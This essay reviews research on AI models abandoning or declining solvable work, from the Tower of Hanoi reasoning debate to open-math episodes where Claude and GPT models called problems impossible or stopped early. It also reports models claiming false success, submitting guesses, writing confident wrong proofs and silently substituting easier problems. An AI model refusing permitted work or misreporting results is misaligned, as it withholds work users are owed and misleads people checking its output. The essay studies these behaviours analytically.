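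M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, and so M(n) = 2^n − 1.

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution without making the method any harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models on tasks of increasing size. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move without software tools, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

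Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a puzzle size that varied with the model. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

The researchers also counted the tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, in each model's reasoning. The count rose with the size of the puzzle but began to fall near the point of collapse, even though the models were mostly far below their token limits. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the results as signs of a fundamental limit on how these models reason, but the drop also looks much like the models abandoning the puzzles early.

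### Lawsen's reply

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. Lawsen wrote the reply with a great deal of help from the model Claude Opus. Some of the reply's arguments are stronger than others.

Its most direct evidence of a model declining to finish is a response someone else obtained while repeating the Hanoi test. The model stopped partway through the moves, writing that it did so "to avoid making this too long". An automatic check would count this as a failure to solve the puzzle. The response shows that models sometimes cut a list short, but not how often.

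Lawsen also noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross by boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet the original test included such cases. A model that correctly called them unsolvable would have scored zero. Lawsen implies that models did this but quotes no such response.

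The third argument concerns space. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not 13. The collapse came much sooner, so the models can't have run out of room at that point. Lawsen suggests that they misjudged how much room they had and stopped too early. (The first version of the reply had assumed that the models wrote out the full list again at every step, which would have used up the space at around seven disks. Lawsen withdrew that assumption after readers objected.)

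Small errors could also produce the collapse without any decision to stop. If a model gets each move right with independent probability q, its chance of listing n moves perfectly is qⁿ. A q of 99.33% reproduces DeepSeek-R1's result with eight disks, and the other rows are calculated from the same q.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at 10 a move | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
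| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 |

At a 3% success rate, 25 attempts are quite likely to all fail, so a steady error rate below 1% per move is enough to look like a sudden collapse. Lawsen objects to this style of argument because it assumes that a model can't notice its own limits and adapt. A constant error rate also would not predict that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

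Finally, Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Their programs were very accurate, though there were too few trials for a firm figure. The models could clearly express the method as code, but the program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so writing it doesn't show that a model could carry out the method move by move for hundreds of moves.

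### Apple's answer

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They had reasonable grounds for keeping their main conclusion. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. Stopping partway through a correct list would not explain these errors. Most of the models also failed the river crossing with three pairs of actors and agents, which takes only 11 moves, far too few for length to matter.

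This answer has a gap, because the researchers analysed only responses in the requested format, which included a list of moves. That filter may have removed some responses in which a model declined to write the list. If so, the mistakes in the remaining responses would still be real, but the published accuracy would not show how often the models declined.

The fall in reasoning tokens is also ambiguous. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles, models tend to skip the step-by-step working and go straight to the final list. If so, some of the effort may have moved from the reasoning into the answer, which the count of reasoning tokens would not include.

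### Cannot, will not, or expects to run out of space

A model may give a short or faulty list of moves because it can't keep them correct, declines tedious work, or wrongly expects to run out of space. These explanations predict different results when the test changes.

| Change to the test | Can't keep the moves correct | Declines tedious work | Expects to run out of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a few moves at a time | Still makes errors | Probably finishes | Finishes |
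| State the true length limit | No change | No change | Writes the full list |
| Suppress the habit of declining | Writes a long list with errors | Writes a correct list | Probably writes a correct list |
| Ask for a program | May succeed | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row explains why Lawsen's program test can't settle the matter: a model could pass it under any of the three explanations.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried the first change on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks. Each answer was short, so running out of space is a poor explanation for the failure.

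The average number of tokens per request dropped on the largest puzzles, as in Apple's results, and the researchers interpret this as the model recognising that the task was beyond it. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the drop disappeared, but the pair did even worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials, the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

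When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested river-crossing puzzles using only solvable cases, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle took up to 200 moves, so a long answer alone did not make the model fail. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The early collapse that Apple had found with three pairs did not recur.

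Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested whether models could carry out a method separately from whether they knew it, by putting the best strategy in the prompt. In one condition they asked for a single move per request, which gives a model little reason to decline because the work is tedious or to expect the answer to exceed the available space. In the Tower of Hanoi, the error rate for each move stayed low, at most 8% for o4-mini with up to 12 disks. When errors are spread out like this, asking several times and taking the most common answer corrects most of them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used single-move requests and voting to solve a tower that takes more than a million moves.

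In a puzzle where red and blue checkers swap sides, the errors clustered on a few hard moves, and on some of these the models were wrong more than half the time. Voting can't correct an error that most of the votes share. The puzzle takes 255 moves with 15 checkers on each side, and GPT-5.2 never finished that version when it chose one move at a time by vote. It finished every time when it also worked out the next eight moves wherever the votes disagreed, then voted again using those longer sequences. Whether it could get past the hard moves therefore depended on how it was asked.

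Small models clearly fail some puzzles because they lack the ability to solve them. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes Qwen3-4B's attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. The model made an illegal move at move 23, continued, and at move 63 stated that all the disks had reached their destination. This response is a hallucination and shows no reluctance to answer.

There is also direct evidence of unwillingness. *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* (Goedecke, 2026) quotes DeepSeek-R1, which notes that a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves and then writes that "generating all those moves manually is impossible". Strictly, this is a false claim about what the model can do, since the list would fill about a sixth of the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed. Goedecke argues that the models in Apple's test would not go past eight disks, and compares this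 to older models that counted from zero to ten and then skipped to "99, 100".

Goedecke also tried the third change in the table, using a tool that edits a model to remove its safety refusals, and found that the edit also stopped the model from calling tasks too hard. A small Qwen model edited this way readily attempted the eight-disk puzzle but went wrong about halfway through. The model's unwillingness to try had hidden its inability to solve the puzzle, so the edit replaced an abstention with an invalid plan. This was one informal trial on a small model.

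The remaining change, stating the true length limit, is the easiest to make, yet neither Apple's prompts nor Lawsen's experiment included it. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that a 30,000-token limit never cut off a Tower of Hanoi answer, but this doesn't show how much space the model expected to have. Goedecke admits that it is hard to tell whether a model underestimates its ability to write a thousand lines or has some sense of its real output limit.

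Most of the failures at around eight disks seem to come from inability, since models made illegal moves early and shorter requests did not help. Unwillingness seems more important for longer lists, where models said they were stopping.

DeepSeek-R1 may have been right to stop there, but it was wrong to call the task impossible. With an 18.2% chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if the penalty L for a wrong list is below about 0.22. With ten disks, declining would have been better under almost any penalty, provided that DeepSeek-R1's low success rate came from errors and not from declining. Answering "I can't do this reliably by hand, but here is a program" would have served most users better than listing a thousand moves with a mistake in them.

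### Newer models and longer plans

Language models have become much better at planning since these tests. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), later extended to newer models, tested them on 360 new tasks without software tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three conventional planners solved 234 with a limit of half an hour per task. When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell further, from 205 to 152.

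GPT-5 also wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, longer than the list that DeepSeek-R1 had called impossible to write. When the names became meaningless, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Corrêa and colleagues report only how many tasks each model solved, so their results do not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed that any of the 115 tasks it did not solve were impossible, as o1-preview might have. Measuring this would require recording every such claim and including unsolvable tasks to see how often the claims were right.

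Differences between current models remain large on the older puzzles. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025, since updated), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 33% of Mystery Blocksworld puzzles without help and Gemini-3-flash 97%. Another language model judged the plans, and the score it gave the same GPT-5.4 answers varied by 6 points between runs, far too little to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash. Gemini-3-flash now solves nearly all the puzzles that a safety filter had kept Gemini 1.5 Pro from answering. The smaller GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size.

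Goedecke finds that current models reliably do repetitive work such as counting to 100 in two languages. They have also become much better at writing programs to do such work, and it is hard to get GPT-5.6 Sol to do it by hand. This makes reluctance harder to measure with puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, where a program is usually the better answer. Goedecke thinks models still give up too soon on open problems in mathematics, where no such shortcut exists.

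## Research mathematics: models that would not try open problems

A language model asked to prove a famous conjecture may reply that the conjecture is open, meaning that nobody has settled it. The reply is true, but it is also an abstention, and nobody can tell at the time whether it is a mistake, because there is no answer key and no program like Fast Downward to work out whether a proof exists. A mistake becomes clear only if the same model later solves the problem. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic described two cases in which a model gave up, resumed after a few short messages and found something new. OpenAI published a prompt designed to keep a model from giving up.

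### An attack on AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher that uses a shared secret key. Its 128-bit version scrambles each message in ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to judge how secure the full cipher is. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher asked the model Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best published attacks. The researcher had built software that let the model propose ideas and test them by experiment.

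At first the model would not engage with the problem. Anthropic says the model claimed that improvement was impossible, though the messages quoted are milder. In one, the model called the versions with five and six rounds "just genuinely hard" and suggested changing the target. In another, it said the search had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". Both statements are reasonable for a cipher that experts have studied for 25 years, but the model was wrong to treat them as reasons to stop.

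The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Claude then rewrote the software's instructions to search for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds. The researcher suggested moving to seven rounds and, while the model worked, sent three more messages of substance:

- A few hours later, when Claude was still looking for simple attacks, the researcher asked for new ones.
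- The next morning, Claude proposed switching to a different cipher, and the researcher said no.
- That night, the researcher asked again for hard findings instead of easy ones.

Three days later, the model found the central idea. After about a billion output tokens, it had an attack on seven-round AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical.

The messages contained no cryptography, but they did more than encourage the model. Each one ruled out a way of finishing early: accepting a simple attack, changing the subject, or settling for a minor result. The first message also led the model to reorganise its search, so a change of attitude alone can't explain the later success.

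In a separate project on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, one Claude agent rejected the key idea as infeasible. Another copy of the model was investigating the same idea and made it work, correcting the premature abstention without a person having to object.

### The prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture

A graph is a set of points joined by lines called edges, and a cycle is a closed loop of edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects part of the graph, so no cycle can pass through it. The cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, states that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. In a tetrahedron, for example, the four triangular faces form such a collection because every edge borders two of them.

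GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* reproduces the model's full instructions, which are largely about not stopping.

| Instruction | Response it discourages | Risk it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that a complete proof exists | Doubting that the problem can be solved | A false proof, if the conjecture is false |
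| Work for at least eight hours before considering giving up | Stopping after the first ideas fail | Wasted computing time |
| Do not answer that the conjecture is open | Reporting its status instead of working on it | Little, since the user already knows |
| Return only a complete proof | Presenting a special case as the result | Overstating an incomplete proof |
| Have hostile agents check every candidate | Accepting a flawed proof | Rejecting a sound one |

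The prompt also allowed up to 64 agents to work at once and explained how to manage them. Most agents were not to be told which approach was currently favoured, so that they wouldn't all follow it. If an approach depended on an unproved statement as hard as the conjecture itself, the model was to mark it as blocked and reopen it only for a new idea. The checking instructions listed specific errors, such as counting an edge the wrong number of times or assuming an equivalent form of the conjecture.

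The instructions were inconsistent about what the model should do if it failed. One line required it to report the strongest result it had rigorously proved and the exact gap that remained. Later lines required it to return only a complete proof and specifically ruled out partial results. A model that followed the later lines strictly could not have finished honestly without a proof.

Instructing the model to assume that a proof exists was safe here because the conjecture is true. The Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for more than 80 years, turned out to be false the same month. A model given the same instruction for that conjecture would have searched for a proof that didn't exist.

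In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in the necessary effort. According to the article, many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid such work by pointing to humans' failed attempts. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon said the proof was surprisingly short. Sutherland suggested that a problem's reputation for difficulty can sustain itself, because experts and students then spend less time on it. Models that learn from what mathematicians write may well learn to see the problem as difficult too, but this prompt can't show that, and OpenAI's document does not include a run with a plain request for comparison.

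### 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one vertical line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the points outside that set.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents (copies of the model working on assigned tasks), while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude did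 not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%.

This differs from the AES case because Claude tried 650 ideas rather than refusing to work. Its initial doubts were partly right. It did not prove the Riemann hypothesis that week, and the mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that there was no pathway from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. Even a bound of 100% would allow exceptions, since a few zeros off the critical line need not change a percentage taken over infinitely many. But Claude was wrong to doubt that it could achieve anything useful along the way.

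Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), an annotated transcript, covers the subagent that made the first breakthrough. Shortly before it was launched, Sumner asked the main Claude session for "more ideas and directions". The session listed seven and launched four, assigning this subagent to bound how many zeros could lie off the line. Fifty minutes in, the subagent concluded that the quantity it was meant to measure was zero in every range it could compute. It dropped that route and, ninety minutes later, used the same mathematical object in the opposite way to argue that at least half of the zeros were on the line. Giving up on the assigned method was right, and it helped because the subagent kept working on the problem.

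The model still had doubts after it had a result. The subagent listed ways its argument could be wrong, with "Too strong to be new" at the top, and asked for referees. The main session responded that "my prior is that it's wrong". Further subagents then looked for errors and re-proved the result from scratch. This kind of doubt can prevent a discovery if it comes before an attempt, but after one it only leads to checking that a surprising claim needs anyway.

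*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter from Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude on the November 2026 proof. Alpöge describes bringing together two ideas from a simplified setting and guiding the work to the right analogous case, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The quoted passages describe a long collaboration with an expert who knew which direction was promising, and they mention no messages of encouragement. The proof is therefore poor evidence that telling a model to "keep going" is effective.

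### Outdated beliefs

Anthropic suggests that Claude may underestimate itself because it learned from its training data that open problems are very hard and that AI models are limited. Most of that text is older than the model and describes weaker systems. Goedecke makes the same argument and calls these expectations "beliefs", without claiming that they resemble human ones. Goedecke expects the problem to shrink as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data, or as models find them through web search.

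Forecasts offer some support for this. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window, and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters were also far too pessimistic. A week before the announcement, they expected a proof around 2035. If that means a 50% chance by 2035 and the chance is the same every day, their forecast implies about a 0.9% chance within 40 days, nearly 20 times Claude's figure.

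The Jacobian conjecture was a more direct test. When polynomials define a transformation of space, the Jacobian determinant measures how the transformation changes volume near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points can land in the same place. On 19 July 2026, Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5, and several mathematicians independently verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Anthropic notes that the prompt included encouragement similar to Sumner's.

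The blogger minimaxir (2026) then showed the counterexample to 14 models that had no web access. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same point. Seven models confirmed it, five wrongly rejected it, arguing that the determinant varied, and one ran out of space. The last, Claude Opus 4.8, asked for more information before giving a verdict. This looks like over-abstention, since the question contained everything needed for the check.

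The five rejections are harder to interpret. These models may have been looking for an error because they had learned that the conjecture was open, or they may have made mistakes in the algebra. Telling these explanations apart would require giving the models an equally complicated determinant unrelated to any famous problem. Each model answered only once per prompt, so the counts could change on a second run.

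### Making agents use their time

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides the best systematic evidence that models stop too soon. Yao, Wang and Zhang gave seven models 50 research problems. Other people or AI systems had solved 40 of them in 2026, and the remaining 10 were still open. The models worked as agents that could run programs but, in the main condition, had no web access. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step.

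Each attempt could last up to three hours. In one set of runs, the session ended when the agent stopped. In the other, if a session ended early without an acceptable proof, the software resumed it, told the agent how much time was left and suggested concrete work to try.

| Model | Median minutes when free to stop | Solved, of 40 | Median minutes when resumed | Solved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
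| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 5.1 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.1 | 2 | 180.0 | 7 |
| GPT-6-luna | 1.7 | 0 | 180.0 | 2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.3 | 2 | 179.2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.2 | 3 | 179.2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.0 | 2 | 180.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180.1 | 0 | 180.0 | 0 |

The three models that stopped within minutes went from 2 solutions between them to 13, while the other four went from 7 to 6, as one would expect if the first three had been abandoning some problems they could solve. Those three still failed on 107 of 120 attempts at solved problems when the software kept resuming them, which shows that most of the problems they had abandoned were beyond them, at least within three hours.

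Most of the solutions were to relatively easy problems. Across all the runs without live web access, 44 of the 53 solutions were to three problems that humans had settled with short constructions. The extra solutions also took a lot of running time. Forty of GPT-6.1-sol's resumed attempts lasted the full three hours, so its five additional solutions took an average of more than 20 hours each. Resuming didn't always get a model working again. Forty-one of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 50 attempts ended because it had stopped using its tools, and it mostly kept repeating that no progress was possible.

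Yao and colleagues also counted how many attempts left a proof file, which allows a rough estimate of how many wrong answers resuming added. For the three models that stopped early, the number of files rose from 28 to 119. Subtracting the solutions leaves 26 unsuccessful files in the first set of runs and 106 in the second, so resuming produced 11 more solutions and 80 more unsuccessful files. If the models had presented all of those files as finished proofs, and nobody could check them, resuming would be worthwhile only with a penalty L below 11/80, or about 0.14. But some were probably unfinished drafts, and the proof checker automatically rejected wrong proofs, which made them nearly harmless.

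These runs are closer to a controlled test than the laboratories' stories are, because the model, the problems and the time limit stayed the same. But the resumed agents received more working time and more messages, so we can't tell which mattered. Each model also made only one attempt per problem in each condition, so much of the variation may be chance, as GLM-5.3's fall from 2 solutions to 0 suggests.

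### Shorter failures on harder problems

A different sign of giving up is how much a model writes before it fails. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, introduced HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. Typical tasks are to find an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, or to build an object that beats the best published one. Level 0 contains ten solved problems for comparison. Levels 1 to 3 are unsolved, and at level 3 a solution would be a major breakthrough. These were the average numbers of output tokens, in thousands, on failed attempts:

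| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Change from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 | −36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 | −31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 | −27% |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 | −9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 | +5% |

Three of the five models made clearly shorter failed attempts as the problems got harder, much as reasoning got shorter in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test. The three open-weight models, whose reasoning is visible, also changed strategy more often on harder problems. Wang and colleagues conclude that models abandon each line of reasoning sooner when a problem is hard.

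The decline is less steady than it appears in the last column. Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude each solved three of the ten level 0 problems, so their level 0 averages rest on seven failures each. Well over half of each model's decline occurs between level 0 and level 1. From level 1 to level 3, the averages fall by 10% to 18%. The levels reflect the researchers' judgement and may contain different kinds of problems, some of which take fewer words to attempt.

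Overall, the models also put considerable work into the problems they failed. DeepSeek averaged 63,000 tokens on wrong answers and 24,700 on correct ones. In one failed attempt at a formula, it wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something", and submitted what it called a guess. In other traces it seemed to be under time pressure, although the prompts mentioned no time limit. Because the task required a formula, the model gave a wrong answer when it gave up, though an honest "I don't know" would have been better.

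### Does the word "open" matter?

If outdated beliefs cause models to give up, labelling an ordinary problem as unsolved should make them do worse. Sai (2026), in *When Math Models Think a Problem Is Unsolved*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, using 20 problems with known answers. Accuracy was 60% with neutral wording and 45% when the prompt suggested the problem might be open, while abstention rose by 5 points. On 20 problems, that is a difference of three correct answers and one abstention. When Sai asked the model to give its answer before the explanation, accuracy was 55% with both wordings. Sai concludes that much of the original gap came from the answer format.

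The pilot provides very little evidence about current models on research problems. A more useful test would give a strong model recently solved problems that it hasn't seen. It would keep the number of agents and tokens fixed and change only whether the prompt describes each problem as open, solved or neither.

The issue came up incidentally in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a proof or counterexample to each of 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent mathematics papers. The model could search the web, and the prompt asked for citations. Some responses seemed to focus more on the literature and the conjecture's status than on solving it. The researchers then gave the 118 unresolved problems to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro without web access and told it not to discuss their status. It produced candidate solutions to 26, and GPT-6 Astra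 Pro then produced 17 more.

More than a third of the conjectures that the first model had left unresolved later received a candidate solution. This share doesn't measure over-abstention, because the later models were stronger and could read the earlier attempts. The study's main advantage is that it also reports failures. Of the 200 conjectures, 75 never received a candidate solution, and another language model rejected about 16% of the 125 candidates. Some counterexamples that passed this review may not refute the conjectures as they were intended. One was a graph with a single vertex, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude.

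### What else changed

Other things changed along with the tone of the messages, so we can't be sure from the laboratories' accounts that encouragement brought out an ability the models already had.

| Episode | Other changes | Reported scale | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | New search instructions, and a move to seven rounds | 1 billion output tokens, about $100,000 | Two researchers for nearly a month |
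| Cycle double cover | Parallel agents with a detailed plan for managing them | Up to 64 agents, at least 8 hours | Hostile agents during the search |
| Zeta zeros | New directions, and a second, deeper search | About 60 subagents, 31 million output tokens | Subagents, two mathematicians and a Lean proof |

More attempts alone can make a large difference. If a single attempt has probability p of producing a correct proof, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

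1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each agent has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance that at least one of 64 agents succeeds is about 47%, even if none of them is more willing to try. This figure is only an illustration, because it assumes the agents are independent, and agents that share ideas are not. In the zeta-zeros work, two of the 60 subagents developed the key ideas, while 30 tried to contribute new ones and could not.

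Selection effects also make these successes hard to interpret, because neither Anthropic's posts nor OpenAI's prompt document reports how many other open problems the same approach failed to solve. If someone told a model to believe in itself on a hundred problems and published only the one success, that case would look much the same as if encouragement had worked every time.

Part of the inference still holds, because a model that never starts cannot succeed, however large its budget. In the AES case, the researcher had to get Claude to start before the billion tokens could be of any use. It is unknown whether kind words do this better than a plain instruction to continue. The messages about AES were more like a supervisor's rejection of inadequate work than moral support.

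### Why pressure needs a check

Making a model keep going until it has a proof also makes it likelier to return a false one. Suppose that a check accepts every correct proof but also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

For p = 1%, the result depends heavily on the check.

| Wrong proofs that pass the check | Accepted proofs that are correct |
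|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The number of attempts, N, doesn't appear in the formula. Running more agents makes it more likely that some proof passes the check, but doesn't make an accepted proof more trustworthy. On harder problems p is smaller, so the check has to be stricter to give the same confidence. That explains why OpenAI's prompt included hostile agents as well as a ban on giving up. It also explains why a Lean proof is so valuable, because it brings f close to zero if the formal statement matches the original problem.

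The AES attack was harder to check because nobody could run it. It requires encryptions of 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. The model found and refined the attack in about a week, but two researchers who were not cryptography experts needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Claude's attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, runs on a desktop computer in under an hour. Anthropic was much more confident in that result because it could test whether the attack recovered a randomly chosen key.

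Plenty of evidence shows that unchecked attempts at research problems can go wrong. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) discusses First Proof, a test of ten unpublished questions from mathematicians' own research. The leading models of the time failed nearly all of them, usually by writing long, well-presented but wrong proofs instead of saying "I don't know". *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) quotes two researchers who solved an optimisation problem with ChatGPT's help in 2025 and found about 80% of its arguments incorrect. A model can also change a problem into an easier one without saying so. *QED* (2026), a system of cooperating agents for writing proofs, includes a word-by-word comparison with the original statement because its designers saw this happen often.

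### Overconfidence, and a model that answered "no answer"

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the model that OpenAI had told not to give up on the cycle double cover conjecture, can also be far too optimistic. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance on each. They removed the problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 of the 87 (10.3%).

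The estimates were more useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. Someone with a limited budget would have done well to try the highest-rated problems first and ignore the percentages themselves.

Because the model chose the problems, the study can't show how often it would have solved those it rated below 50%, where any over-abstention would be. Choosing problems for their high estimates also tends to select estimates that are too high. The list also left out the most famous problems. A model might dismiss those because its training data describes so many failed attempts, yet overrate its chances on obscure problems that have no such record. That would reconcile these results with the AES case, but nobody has tested this explanation directly. A general instruction to be more confident would be a poor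 remedy, since the model was already too confident on these 87 problems.

On some problems, stopping is the right response. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but responded "no answer" to the hardest one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he was pleased that the model had not made up a solution. Brown also described a Stanford mathematician who had sent the same unsolved problem for each new reasoning model to try. Earlier models had returned wrong answers, while the new one recognised that it couldn't solve the problem.

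The olympiad problem had a solution, and the model did not deny this by writing "no answer". It had evidently not found a solution in the time allowed, and there is no sign that it could have, so this seems to have been a correct abstention. Abstaining gained the model nothing in the contest, where a wrong proof and a blank page can both score zero, but it saved the graders from having to find the error in a false proof. OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, written a year later, would not have allowed "no answer".

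## Mathematics questions with no answer: the opposite failure

Some mathematics questions have no answer, and the right response is to say so. Researchers often create such questions by removing or changing a condition in a solvable problem. Models that fail on them usually hallucinate, filling the gap with an assumption and solving a different problem. These questions also matter for over-abstention, because a model that learns to decline flawed questions may start declining sound ones.

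### How removing a condition changes the answer

Someone writes the whole numbers from 1 to n on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number did they erase?

Erasing one of the numbers from 1 to n leaves an average between n/2 and n/2 + 1. The average is 602/17, or about 35.4, so n must be 69 or 70. The remaining n − 1 numbers add up to a whole number, so n − 1 must be a multiple of 17, which gives n = 69. The numbers from 1 to 69 add up to 2,415 and the remaining 68 add up to 68 × 602/17 = 2,408, so the erased number was 7.

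In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) removed the condition that the numbers start at 1 but kept the condition that they are consecutive. Nobody can determine the answer to the new problem, because 7 still fits and so does 37. The numbers from 27 to 44 add up to 639, and erasing 37 leaves 17 numbers that add up to 602. One model answered 37 using correct arithmetic, but the answer was a hallucination because the model had assumed, for no reason, that there were 18 numbers.

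Abstaining is correct only if a missing fact could change the answer, as in the blackboard problem. The marriage puzzle also leaves out a fact, but it can still be answered because the answer is the same whatever that fact is.

Song and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to alter competition problems in this and four other ways, such as making a condition vague or deleting the question itself. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 87% of the changes had worked. Even some of the published examples are debatable. In one, a clock's hands form an angle at 2:15, and the solver must find "the previous angle". Many readers would take that to mean the angle just mentioned, which is 22.5 degrees.

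### AbstentionBench and its judge

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, brought together 20 sets of questions covering six situations in which a model should abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context leaves out a necessary fact.
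- The user's intention is unclear.

One question with missing context is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in existing test problems. They also kept the original versions in the test.

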